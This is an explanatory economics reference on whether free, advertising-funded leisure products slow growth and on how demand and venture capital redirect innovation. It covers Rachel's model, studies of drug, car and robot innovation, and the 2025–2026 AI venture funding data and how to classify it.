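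The best evidence for Rachel's mechanism covers only young men. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) used time diaries to infer how much video games and other recreational computing had improved. They estimate that these improvements lowered the working hours of American men aged 21 to 30 by 2%, which is much of the gap that opened between their hours and those of older men after 2004. The effect equals only about five years of the decline that Rachel's model produces for everyone, and young men are probably unusually keen on games.

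Rachel also compares the model's technology term, A, directly with measured productivity, although the two are defined differently. A multiplies only labor, so a drop of 0.8 percentage points in its growth lowers growth in total factor productivity, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it, by about 0.5 points (0.8 times labor's share, 0.65). Using the Bureau's definition for both would reduce the part of the slowdown that the model explains from about a half to about a third.

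The model fits the data on research less well. It implies that the share of labor going into research falls as growth slows, but the actual share of resources going to research has risen for decades. Rachel acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that trends outside the model, such as globalization and better information technology, could explain it.

### Too much free leisure, or too little

Rachel's conclusions about welfare changed between versions of the paper. The July 2019 version describes two opposing problems. Platforms may supply too few leisure products at any given moment, because they seek advertising revenue rather than benefits to users, but too many over time, because leisure slows future productivity. In a column that May, Rachel called the overall direction unclear.

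Rachel's March 2022 version is more pessimistic. He concludes in the abstract that free products leave societies "persistently worse-off". He compares an economy with platforms to one in which they never appeared. If labor income equals consumption and the long-run growth rates apply from the start, his formulas imply that consumption after 50 years is about 45% lower than it would be without platforms. Better leisure would be worth as much to people as a 25% rise in consumption, far too little to make up the difference. The gain starts growing faster than the loss only after about 275 years, and total well-being overtakes the path without platforms only after about 475.

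People can end up worse off in this model even though each chooses freely. Someone who works an hour less presumably considers the lost pay, but not that when everyone does the same, research hours fall, progress slows and later wages are lower. In the same version, Rachel shows that if ordinary technology grew at a fixed rate regardless of hours, free products would always make people better off.

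The November 2022 version drops the "worse-off" claim from its abstract and finds that the market probably supplies too few leisure products. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since the March version also found undersupply. The new version makes a different comparison, in which Rachel holds ordinary technology fixed and asks how a planner who cared about households' well-being would divide workers between ordinary goods and leisure products.

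In this version, the market puts about 1.3% of labor into leisure products, regardless of how much people like them. The planner's choice depends on the weight people place on having more of these products, relative to ordinary consumption. With Rachel's other parameter values, the planner would put 3.9% of labor there if the weight is 0.25, three times the market's share, but only 0.6% if it is 0.22.

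The market supplies too many leisure products only when the weight lies between about 0.217 and 0.226. Rachel considers this range too narrow to matter, especially since surveys find that people value free online services highly. But the range stops at 0.217 only because he assumes the weight is no lower. If it were, more leisure products would make people worse off, and the planner would want even fewer. He notes that working hours could fall similarly if the products merely made work feel worse by comparison, and that a planner would then want none of them. In March he had cited evidence associating heavy use of some leisure technologies with depression, anxiety and poor sleep, and wrote that adding habit and addiction to the model would strengthen his negative results.

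The undersupply finding mostly depends on whether people's use of a product shows that it benefits them. That inference seems reasonable for a free documentary channel and more doubtful for a feed designed to be hard to put down. Products that are used worldwide may also attract more development than the model suggests, since a platform can earn advertising revenue in every country from the same invention.

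Rachel's model also gives a reason to prefer subscriptions to advertising. If users paid platforms directly, platforms would have an incentive to make what users value, and he shows that the market could then supply the right amount of it. This holds only if platforms earn nothing from advertising, competitors can't give away copies, and ordinary companies behave competitively.

Slower growth isn't by itself evidence of a market failure. In the full November model, where technology changes over time, even the planner's economy has the same long-run growth rates as the market economy. People who enjoy leisure more may reasonably take some of their progress as leisure.

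### Applying the model to AI

In Rachel's model, researchers are human, copies are free, and platforms sell only advertising. AI may change all three. He doesn't analyze these changes, so what follows is mostly inference from his equations.

Falling hours slow technology growth because research takes human time, so the slowdown shrinks as AI does more of the research. Suppose people contribute a fraction θ of research effort and AI contributes the rest, in the sense that a 1% fall in human hours lowers total effort by θ%. The 0.4% annual decline in hours then lowers technology growth by 0.8 × θ percentage points. That is 0.8 points if people do all the research, 0.2 if θ = 0.25, and zero if AI does all of it.

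The fraction may not stay small, though. If some research tasks still need people, those tasks could become bottlenecks, and human hours would matter more as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes several such growth models. In one, by Jones and Tonetti, AI can automate both research and production, but slowly improving tasks still hold back growth. In another, growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

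A different link between leisure and growth would remain even if research were automated. In an appendix, Rachel considers an economy in which research uses up output instead of researchers' time. People who work less produce and buy less, so a new product has a smaller market and companies spend less on inventing one. If doubling research spending raised the chance of success by about 41%, a 10% fall in hours would lower the growth rate by 10%, for example from 2% to 1.8%. This link would also weaken if machines did most of the production, since output would then depend little on how long people work.

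It isn't clear that AI reduces working hours. Suh and Oh find in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) that it cuts working time by 3.8% among Korean workers, while Jiang, Park and colleagues argue that it may worsen overwork.

Even at full strength, the effect in the model lowers annual growth in output per person by only 1.2 percentage points. That is a lot over 70 years but small compared with the jump from 5% to 20% in Davidson's measure of impact takeoff. Lost working hours therefore seem unlikely to much slow a takeoff that lasts a few years. They could still have delayed its start by slowing the research that led up to it.

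In an automated economy, research projects would compete for chips instead of researchers. A chip testing a new recommendation system can't also simulate a battery. With Rachel's parameter values, advertising would pull only a few percent of research capacity toward leisure products, but those values reflect decades of television and websites rather than current spending on AI.

In Rachel's model, serving another user is free, which is why platforms admit everyone and why a small sector can affect the whole economy. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) describes generative AI as pushing the cost of producing content toward zero while human attention stays scarce. This description fits a video that AI generates once and a million people watch, but an AI companion has to compute a new reply for each person, so its costs rise with use.

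Suppose an hour of someone's attention is worth 10 cents to advertisers. A platform can afford to give away a video feed that costs a tenth of a cent per hour, but not an AI companion that costs 15 cents. It would have to charge for the companion, limit its use or make it cheaper. Charging would give the platform a reason to care what the companion is worth to users, but would also keep out some people who would have used it for free. Hours worked would therefore fall less, at least until computing costs came down.

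In a different appendix, Rachel considers leisure that also requires things people buy, such as a phone or a broadband connection. People would have to keep working to afford these, so hours would level off above zero. Research hours would then grow with the population again, and technology growth would climb back toward 2%. The economy would still be poorer than if hours had never fallen, but the lower growth rate would be temporary.

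Industry may be able to reuse technology developed for attention products, such as a better vision model. Rachel shows that long-run growth rates in his model stay the same when leisure researchers and ordinary researchers can use each other's findings, because those rates depend on how fast research hours grow. The level of technology can still rise. In the version he sketches, leisure research would offset the 7% loss from moving researchers to leisure research if it added knowledge worth about 8% of the ordinary stock. The decline in hours would still slow growth.

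Sharing knowledge is different from paying for research. In Rachel's main model, new platforms enter until none makes a profit, so they have no surplus to spend on research or anything else. Meta's advertising income helps pay for general AI models, and Rachel's model leaves out this kind of funding, which could more than offset the loss of researchers to attention products. But the money comes from advertisers, some of which would have spent part of it on their own research. The net gain depends on how much of that research is displaced by advertising spending, and on how useful Meta's models are to anyone making products other than feeds.

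## Studies of whether money and demand redirect innovation

Acemoglu and Rachel both assume in their models that inventors go where the profit is. This is hard to test because good inventions create their own markets. Phone makers do a lot of research and sell a lot of phones, but much of the research came before the sales. Economists therefore look for changes in demand unrelated to the technology itself, such as a baby boom or a new fuel tax.

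### Market size and new drugs

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn used the aging of American baby boomers to study how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the boomers reached middle age, the potential market grew for drugs used mostly by middle-aged people and shrank for drugs used mostly by young people. For each category of drug, they held the age pattern of use fixed and calculated how much changes in population and income alone would have changed the market. They then compared this potential market with the number of new drugs the Food and Drug Administration approved.

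A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generic copies. For drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, the increase was 4% to 6%.

These responses look enormous partly because of how Acemoglu and Linn define the market. In a separate dataset, they found that when a category's potential market was 1% larger, its actual market was about 4% larger. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual sales, as their theory predicts.

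In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much smaller response using worldwide drug revenues from 1997 to 2007. To isolate changes in demand, they used only the part of revenue predicted by deaths from each type of disease and countries' GDP. A 10% larger market led to only about 2.3% more new drugs, or one new drug for around every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They suggest the response is small because a growing market attracts competitors who push down profit margins, or because companies develop the best ideas first and find later ones more expensive.

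Most earlier estimates that Dubois and colleagues review are near 0.5, meaning 0.5% more innovation for a 1% larger market. Two studies of US policy changes found far larger responses, of 2.75 for vaccines and 2.8 for early-stage clinical trials. Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count, since a company can start many more trials without finding many more drugs that work. A study of AI that counted new startups would have the same problem, because many of them will never produce anything useful.

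Drugs take 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, yet new ones tend to arrive at about the time their market grows. Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to the demand they expect 10 to 20 years later. They can do this because they can predict quite well how many 60-year-olds there will be in 2040. Nobody has a comparable forecast for AI companions or warehouse robots, so investors in those products probably depend more on recent sales and guesses.

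### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied US patents from 1970 to 1994. He found that higher energy prices and a more useful stock of existing knowledge, which he measured using patent citations, both led to more energy-saving inventions. But he used national data, and energy prices often jump at the same time as other economic shocks that affect research.

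Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, compared companies within the car industry. A company that sells mostly in Germany faces different fuel taxes from one that sells mostly in the United States. They used the countries where each company had patented before 1986 to estimate where it expected to sell, and from that calculated a fuel price for each of 3,412 companies from 1986 to 2005.

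A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents for "clean" vehicles (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and about 6% fewer for "dirty" ones (internal combustion). Customers can buy one kind of car instead of the other, so expensive fuel enlarges the market for clean cars. Food and videos aren't substitutes like this, so the result doesn't establish how growth in attention products would affect industrial automation.

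Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence. A company with 10% more past dirty patents produced 5% to 6% more new dirty patents, but only a little over 1% more clean ones. A company's clean patenting also rose by 2.7% when other companies' stock of clean inventions grew by 10% in the countries where its inventors worked.

The car industry still shifted toward clean patents. Companies filed about one for every ten dirty ones each year in the 1980s, and six for every ten by 2005.

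### Expensive workers and robots

Acemoglu's older model showed that the market size effect can push innovation in either direction. The effect of labor costs is clearer in *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021). In that paper's model, machines can do some of the same tasks as workers, so a higher wage always makes automation more attractive.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this with data on aging. People under about 56 do most of the manual work that industrial robots take over, so factories should want more robots where this group is shrinking relative to older workers. But a country with plenty of factory jobs might also attract young migrants, which would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this problem, they predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984.

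Countries added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014 when their ratio of older to younger workers rose by 10 percentage points. The average increase was 3 robots per thousand. Aging alone explains about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

Aging also seems to affect invention. A 20-point increase in the aging measure, about the difference between Germany and the United States, raised robotics patents by 24% relative to all patents. Patents for computers, nanotechnology and pharmaceuticals showed no similar increase, so aging countries weren't simply inventing more of everything. The patent result is less secure than the one for adoption. When Acemoglu and Restrepo control for a country's total patents and the size of its manufacturing sector, the estimate across all 69 countries is smaller and too imprecise to rule out zero, although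 the result holds up among the richer countries.

Germany and Japan produced more than 80% of the robots that factories installed worldwide in 2017, and exported them to over 50 countries. A country with a young workforce can therefore import robots that were developed partly because an older country was short of workers.

In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues studied wages directly. Machine makers sell to factories in many countries, so the relevant wages are those their customers pay. Like Aghion and colleagues, they estimated each company's markets from its earlier patents. Their data cover 3,236 companies from 1997 to 2011 and wages in 41 countries. To identify automation, they searched patent texts for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the technical categories where those terms were common, and counted every patent in those categories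 as automation.

Hémous and colleagues found that when customers' low-skill wages rose by 1%, machine makers applied for 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later. The same companies' other machinery patents didn't respond, so a general boom in machinery is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also studied Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which economists credit with reducing labor costs, especially for less-skilled workers. After the reforms, foreign machine makers that depended more on Germany produced fewer automation inventions.

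A small rise in wages can make automation much more profitable, because a machine saves only the difference between its cost and the worker's. If a robot costs $24 an hour and a worker costs $25, a 5% raise for the worker increases the saving from $1 to $2.25 an hour.

Higher pay for *skilled* workers had the opposite effect, of similar size. University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* (2025) explains that factories often need highly qualified people to install and operate the machines. If all wages rise together, the two effects roughly cancel. The effect of skilled wages also suggests that work software could encourage industrial automation. If AI made robots cheaper to program and maintain, factories would need fewer skilled workers per robot, and better robots would be more profitable to develop. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the patents in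 this study predate modern AI.

### A worked example

Suppose AI researchers produce 100 advances a year for attention products and 100 for industrial automation. Advertising revenue then rises by 25%, while low-skill wages in factories and warehouses rise by 5%.

The studies above contain no elasticity for attention products, so this example uses the range for drugs, from 0.23 (Dubois and colleagues) to 1 (the proportional response that Acemoglu and Linn infer). For automation, it uses the range of 2 to 5 from Hémous and colleagues. With an elasticity of 0.23, a 25% rise in revenue multiplies the number of advances by 1.25^0.23, or about 1.05.

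| Assumed responses | Attention advances | Automation advances | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Attention 0.23, automation 5 | 105 | 128 | 45% |
| Attention 1, automation 2 | 125 | 110 | 53% |
| Attention 0.23, skilled pay also up 5% | 105 | 100 | 51% |
| Attention 1, skilled pay also up 5% | 125 | 100 | 56% |

If skilled pay stays the same, attention's share could rise or fall, even though advertising grew five times as fast as wages. If skilled pay also rises, attention's share increases in both cases.

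The example makes the strong assumption that AI research responds to profit as drug and machinery research does. Each of these studies covers one industry or one family of machines, and AI companies can release a product in weeks without waiting for a regulator. The example also assumes that robot makers' customers everywhere face the same wage rise, and that there are enough researchers to produce up to 18% more advances in total. If the number of researchers is fixed, gains in one field have to come partly at the expense of the other or of work software.

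Another problem with using these estimates to forecast AI in 2028 is that they measure responses that happen at quite different speeds. The automation estimate describes patents two years after the wage change, while the drug estimates reflect decisions that companies made many years earlier.

Finally, "advances" in the example means something like patents or new drugs, which are imperfect measures of progress. A minor change to a gripper and a major breakthrough can each count as one patent. Software companies can also keep a better ranking method secret, so patents probably undercount progress in attention products compared with machines.

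### From robots to AI

Investment in one kind of product can also redirect research toward technology that every kind uses. *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift* (Cong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied US public companies from 2004 to 2019. It measured a company's exposure to robots by how often its annual reports mentioned them. Companies that work on AI might also tend to talk about robots, so the paper predicted exposure from the number of robots per worker in the same industries in five European countries.

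Companies with more exposure to robots shifted their patenting toward AI, especially if they already had experience in AI research or generated a lot of data. Cong and colleagues attribute this shift to the fact that AI makes robots more useful, while robots collect data that helps develop AI. These companies also spent more on research but produced somewhat fewer patents over the next few years, perhaps because AI inventions need larger teams and the companies were still learning.

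The direction of the result is more believable than its size. One measure scores, from 0 to 1, how similar the technologies a company patents are to those it patents five years later. The estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure is a 0.88 drop in this score, almost the whole scale. European robot use may also be a poor way to isolate cause and effect, because the same shock, such as cheaper cameras, could lead an industry to adopt both robots and AI.

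Part of the shift could also just be companies that use robots inventing better robots, because Cong and colleagues' main keyword list for AI patents includes robotics terms. They got similar results with a US patent office classification that has no separate robotics category, but the effect there was among the strongest for planning and control, which robots also need.

If the finding holds, some of the money spent on industrial automation ends up improving the general layer. Drug research can also end up serving an unplanned purpose. Acemoglu and Linn mention Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and chest pain. Studies of directed innovation can show that demand for a product led to more inventions of a certain type, but not how people will eventually use those inventions.

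### What venture capital selects

The studies so far are about customer demand. Venture capitalists fund companies before they have many customers, so these investors' preferences can affect which technologies reach the market.

Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner tested whether venture capital increases innovation in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000), using data on 20 US manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. Because venture capital might go to industries that are about to invent a lot anyway, they used a 1979 rule change that made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital. The change increased the supply of money for reasons unrelated to any particular technology.

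"Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation" (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) estimated that a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital was less than 3% as large as corporate research spending but may have accounted for about 8% of industrial innovations. To test whether venture capital caused the extra patents, the paper used a 1979 rule change that made it easier for US pension funds to invest in venture capital. One weakness is that the rule changed for every industry at once, so the test depends on the industries that already attracted venture capital gaining the most from the change. Some of those, such as computing, might have taken off in the 1980s regardless.

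In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Lerner and Ramana Nanda argue that only a narrow band of technologies suits venture investors. They also worry that a fairly small number of investors control much of the money and so strongly influence where it goes.

The structure of a venture fund explains much of this. A typical fund lasts about ten years, and its managers have to find companies, help them grow and sell the fund's stakes within that time. They also expect most of their investments to fail, so they put in a little money at first and more only if the early results are good.

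An app and a factory robot might each cost $21 million to develop and have a 10% chance of being worth $300 million. A $1 million trial shows whether the app will work, so investors spend the other $20 million only one time in ten. Their expected cost is $3 million for an expected value of $30 million, a return of 10 times their money. Investors can't tell whether the robot works until the company has built it and run it in a real factory, so they always spend the full $21 million and get back about 1.4 times their money on average. If that takes eight years, the return is under 5% a year, even though the robot is as likely to succeed as the app and would be just as valuable.

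Michael Ewens, Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found this pattern in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018). When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, internet startups no longer had to buy servers before testing an idea. Investors responded by giving small amounts to more startups and abandoning more of them. Funding shifted toward ideas they could test quickly and cheaply, and complex technologies received a smaller share.

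Venture capital was a poor fit for clean energy. Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and colleagues report in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2017) that venture investors put over $25 billion into the field between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it. Companies developing new materials, chemicals and hardware did especially badly because they needed a lot of money and time to find out whether their products would sell. The financial crisis and cheap natural gas also hurt them, so the structure of venture funds wasn't the only cause.

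All this supports the idea that venture capital favors software over factories, but not that it favors attention products over work software, since the two are about equally cheap to test. Robotics could become a better fit for venture capital if companies learned to test robots reliably in simulation before building them.

In *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), Paul Gompers and Lerner found that when inflows to venture funds doubled, the prices the funds paid for stakes rose 7% to 21%. Some of the extra money in a boom therefore goes to higher prices for stakes in the same companies.

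But booms also change which companies get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), compared startups that first raised venture money in hot and cold markets. Those funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but the ones that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which were cited more often. Investors seem to have backed riskier and more original companies, not just worse ones. To separate the effect of more money from the effect of better opportunities, they used fundraising by buyout funds, which buy mature companies but raise money from many of the same institutions as venture funds.

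Bryan and colleagues' racing model predicts nearly the opposite, that a boom pushes companies toward quick projects. Both effects could occur together, because a boom also makes investors more confident that someone will fund the next stage of a slow project. That confidence matters most for companies such as robot makers, which may need several more rounds of funding before they have anything to sell. If investment falls before then, a promising robot may never reach a factory.

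## Venture financing records

In 2025 and 2026, venture investors put most of their AI money into a small number of companies that develop models or run data centers, even though they like ideas they can test quickly and cheaply, such as apps. These companies are hard to classify as makers of either attention products or industrial automation.

### Where the money went in 2025

Venture investors worldwide invested $427.1 billion in 2025, and $258.7 billion of that, or 61%, went to AI companies, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. AI's share was 30% in 2022.

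The largest category was "IT infrastructure and hosting", with $109.3 billion, or 42% of the AI total. AI companies in health care, drugs and biotechnology received about $20 billion.

The infrastructure category includes model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well as data centers, so it is close to what this reference calls the general layer. Its funding more than doubled from $47.4 billion in 2024, though the total doesn't show how much of the increase paid for buildings and chips rather than researchers.

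In the same brief, the OECD counts only $35.3 billion for "generative AI" companies, whose models produce text, images and other content. That is about 14% of AI venture investment, and a reader who saw only this figure could conclude that chatbots were a minor interest for investors. But Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports $73.6 billion for generative AI in just the first three quarters of 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The two counts probably cover different sets of companies.

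Mobility and autonomous vehicles attracted more AI venture money than any other industry between 2012 and 2022, before the current boom. Companies in this category raised $147.4 billion, 94% of which went to companies in the United States and China. The category may include ride-hailing apps, so some of the money may not have paid for self-driving. The total is still good evidence that investors have no fixed preference for software, since they funded a physical technology for many years when they expected an enormous market for it.

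### The first nine months of 2026

Worldwide venture investment was $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $227.4 billion in the second, according to *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) by the accounting firm KPMG, which uses data from the research company PitchBook. KPMG's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to $508.2 billion, so investors spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. KPMG counts another $170.9 billion in the third quarter.

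OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the growth. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second, in what KPMG describes as the second-largest venture funding round ever. Over nine months the two companies raised $227 billion, about a third of all venture investment, according to figures from the research company CB Insights in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* ("World venture capital sets a record", 2026).

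Venture funding is even more concentrated in the United States. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) reports that US companies raised $515.8 billion in those nine months and that 82.7% of it went to AI companies. In the first half of the year, rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture money (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*).

AI received a somewhat smaller share of venture money in the third quarter than in either of the two previous quarters, according to data from Crunchbase, another research company. It raised $102 billion of the $159 billion invested worldwide, or 64%. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives these figures and adds that a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, up from 16 in the second quarter. Robotics, aerospace, semiconductors,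 data centers and energy each drew $10 billion or more. KPMG also sees investors' interest spreading from consumer applications and general-purpose models to robots and other physical uses of AI.

Traditional venture funds may not have made the most important of these decisions. US venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of what US startups received. Funds also invest money they raised in earlier years, and foreign investors contribute as well, but large companies are clearly involved in many of the biggest rounds. According to KPMG, corporate investors took part in rounds worth $274.6 billion in the first quarter, 82% of the worldwide total. That figure includes the full value of each round, so the companies' own contributions were smaller.

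Unlike an ordinary venture fund, a company that sells chips or cloud computing has an extra reason to fund an AI lab, because the lab may become one of its largest customers. The argument that ten-year funds prefer cheap tests therefore probably explains small and medium-sized rounds better than it explains OpenAI's.

### Money for robots and self-driving vehicles

PitchBook's *AI风险投资趋势* ("AI venture capital trends") divides AI companies into four segments. "Horizontal platforms" are general-purpose tools, such as language models, and infrastructure that many industries share. "Vertical applications" are products for one sector, such as law or medicine. The other two segments are semiconductors and autonomous machines.

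Autonomous machine companies raised $29 billion in 118 deals in a record first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. AI companies raised $255.5 billion in total, according to *2026年第一季度AI风险投资趋势*, a Chinese repost of PitchBook's review of the quarter. Autonomous machine companies received 11% of that, and semiconductor companies received $5 billion, or 2%.

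A single $16 billion round for Waymo makes up more than half of the money raised for autonomous machines. The other 117 deals total about $13 billion, at least a third more than the whole segment raised in the previous quarter. Investment therefore grew even without Waymo, though by much less than it did with Waymo included.

CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) reports $40.7 billion in venture funding for robotics in 2025, about 9% of that year's total.

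None of these figures measures industrial automation alone, since autonomous machines include robotaxis. Military technology is also hard to classify. Anduril, which uses AI in defense equipment, raised $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and an analyst could reasonably file it under defense, robotics or software.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025) reports that Crunchbase's "hardware" sector raised $16.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That sum combines large rounds for robots, semiconductors, quantum computers and data infrastructure, so it can't be the baseline for measuring how much robotics has grown since.

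### Is OpenAI a consumer company?

AI venture totals for early 2026 depend heavily on how the four largest deals are classified. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) lists $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. With Waymo's $16 billion, the total is $188 billion, nearly three quarters of all AI venture investment in PitchBook's data for the quarter.

Here are four ways to sort that money. The percentages are rounded, so they don't all sum to 100.

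| Rule for sorting the four deals | Consumer products | Work software | Physical automation | General layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what the company builds | 0% | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| The same, but OpenAI is a consumer company | 65% | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| The same, but OpenAI is split by how people use ChatGPT | 44% | 21% | 9% | 27% |
| By who the main users are | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The first rule classifies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as model developers, which leaves consumer products with a 0% share. The second rule differs only in classifying OpenAI under consumer products, because ChatGPT is its best-known product, and this raises the consumer share to 65%.

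The third rule uses OpenAI's finding that work makes up 32.2% of requests to the consumer version of ChatGPT. It assigns that share of the $122 billion to work software and the rest to consumers. The consumer share is probably still too high, because the finding leaves out company accounts and Codex.

Under the last rule, Waymo and xAI count as consumer companies because the public rides in Waymo's cars and uses xAI's chatbot. Anthropic counts as work software because it sells heavily to businesses and programmers. Physical automation no longer appears in the table, even though investors have just put $16 billion into self-driving cars.

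The consumer column doesn't measure investment in attention products under any of these rules. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT to check a rental contract is a consumer, but OpenAI earns nothing extra from her subscription if she spends another hour in the app. If OpenAI is the only consumer company among these four deals, the 65% is better understood as an upper limit on the share of the money that went to attention products.

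The best rule depends on the purpose. For predicting growth, sorting by what the company builds seems most useful, because OpenAI can move its models and chips from one product to another. For predicting harms to users, sorting by who uses the product makes more sense. But who the users are can also affect what a company builds. A lab that expects most of its income from people chatting in the evening has a reason to train its models to be good company, and some of that training will be of little use to a programmer.

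Even over a longer period, the split between categories depends heavily on how one company is classified. In the CB Insights data, OpenAI raised $132 billion of the $495.5 billion that went to AI companies in the first nine months of 2026, so moving it to another category moves about 27% of the money.

### Consumer applications and AI companions

Smaller startups are easier to classify, because most of them make one product. Bellomo and Waldock (2026), in *The State of Consumer AI*, sort consumer AI companies into 26 groups for PitchBook. Their data cover the 12 months up to March 3, 2026. These are some of the groups:

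| Type of company | Funding ($ million) | Deals | Change in funding from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labs and answer engines | 66,367 | 31 | +108% |
| Personal finance and insurance | 8,228 | 71 | +216% |
| Consumer robots | 3,289 | 25 | +197% |
| AI-enabled marketplaces | 2,695 | 88 | −25% |
| Generation of images, video and other media | 2,349 | 37 | +101% |
| Social media | 285 | 36 | +2% |
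| Gaming and streaming | 239 | 40 | −87% |
| AI companions and chatbots | 138 | 16 | −7% |

The groups raised $89.4 billion in total, 74% of which went to research labs and answer engines. The total excludes OpenAI's $122 billion round, which would more than double it.

Bellomo and Waldock also report $3.4 billion for a broader segment called "entertainment and social", but this is a poor measure of funding for attention products because $2.7 billion of it went to marketplaces. Companions, games, streaming, social media and virtual events together raised only $698 million, which is less than 1% of consumer AI funding and about a fifth of what consumer robots raised.

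These figures are surprisingly low for the products that investors are supposed to want most. One explanation is that startups expect to lose to companies that already have the users. Bellomo and Waldock point out that consumer startups have to compete with free products from research labs, which can afford to subsidize hundreds of millions of people. A new companion app competes with ChatGPT for conversation and with Instagram for users' free time. Attention products could be very profitable for Meta and still be a bad investment for a new company.

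Companion apps also don't take much money to build, because a small team can use a model that somebody else trained. The average companion deal in these data was worth about $9 million and the average consumer robot deal about $132 million, so the amounts invested are a poor measure of how many people are trying to build each product.

### Deal value and deal count

Ranking categories by number of deals instead of dollars can reverse their order. Investors made 94 deals with companies working on companions, games, streaming, social media and virtual events, and 25 with makers of consumer robots.

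According to Kommersant, worldwide venture investment doubled in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier, while the number of deals fell by 18%. Investment in AI rose to 2.8 times its year-earlier level, while the number of AI deals fell by 21%. AI companies received 71% of the money in 35% of the deals.

A few giant rounds account for most of this difference. The average deal was worth $49.8 million, but the median was $3.4 million. The OECD found the same pattern for AI companies in 2025, with an average of $35.8 million and a median of $5 million. Five deals that year made up about a quarter of all AI venture investment.

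Suppose a fund gives $5 million each to 20 entertainment apps and $400 million to one robot maker. Entertainment gets 95% of the deals but only 20% of the money. The deal count helps a reader estimate how many teams are experimenting with each product, and the dollar total how much they can spend on engineers and equipment. Neither figure shows which product the fund thinks is more promising, because apps cost less to test.

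Changes in funding over time are more informative when the number of deals moves in the same direction. Funding for consumer robots nearly tripled in Bellomo and Waldock's data, and the number of deals rose by 39%, so the growth didn't come only from one company raising a huge round. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that deal counts were accelerating in both vertical applications and autonomous machines during 2025, even though horizontal platforms received far more money. This is some of the better evidence that investors' interest in machines has broadened, since it predates Waymo's $16 billion round.

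Early-stage deals may help predict where AI investment goes next. According to the OECD, they made up just over three quarters of AI deals in 2025 but only about a quarter of the value. A shift toward industrial robots among early-stage companies would therefore barely change the dollar totals for several years.

The ranking of AI segments by deal value can change within months. In the last quarter of 2025, vertical applications ranked first among PitchBook's four segments in both value and deal count, according to PitchBook's *2025年第四季度人工智能风险投资趋势*, a Chinese repost of its review of that quarter. PitchBook suggested that 2026 might bring a broader rebalancing among the segments. In the next quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $172 billion, and horizontal platforms' total for the latest 12 months reached $299 billion. Extending the trend from late 2025 would not have predicted this concentration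 of venture money, the largest on record.

### Why the databases disagree

At least four companies compile the figures behind these reports, and their totals differ by tens of billions of dollars.

| Database | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preqin, which the OECD uses | $427.1 billion | | |
| CB Insights | $469 billion | $511.1 billion | $187.2 billion |
| PitchBook, as KPMG reports it | $508.2 billion | $560.3 billion | $170.9 billion |
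| Crunchbase | | | $159 billion |

CB Insights reports a lower total than PitchBook for the first half of 2026 but a higher one for the third quarter, so no single correction would make their totals match.

CB Insights and Crunchbase report different figures partly because they date or count rounds differently. CB Insights lists a $10 billion round for OpenAI as the largest of the third quarter. Crunchbase lists two $5 billion rounds as the largest, one for the data company Databricks and one for the AI lab Safe Superintelligence. Crunchbase may have put OpenAI's round in another quarter or not counted it as venture capital.

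The definition of venture capital is unclear. For example, the largest European rounds in CB Insights' figures for that quarter include $2.2 billion for Liverpool FC, a football club founded in 1892.

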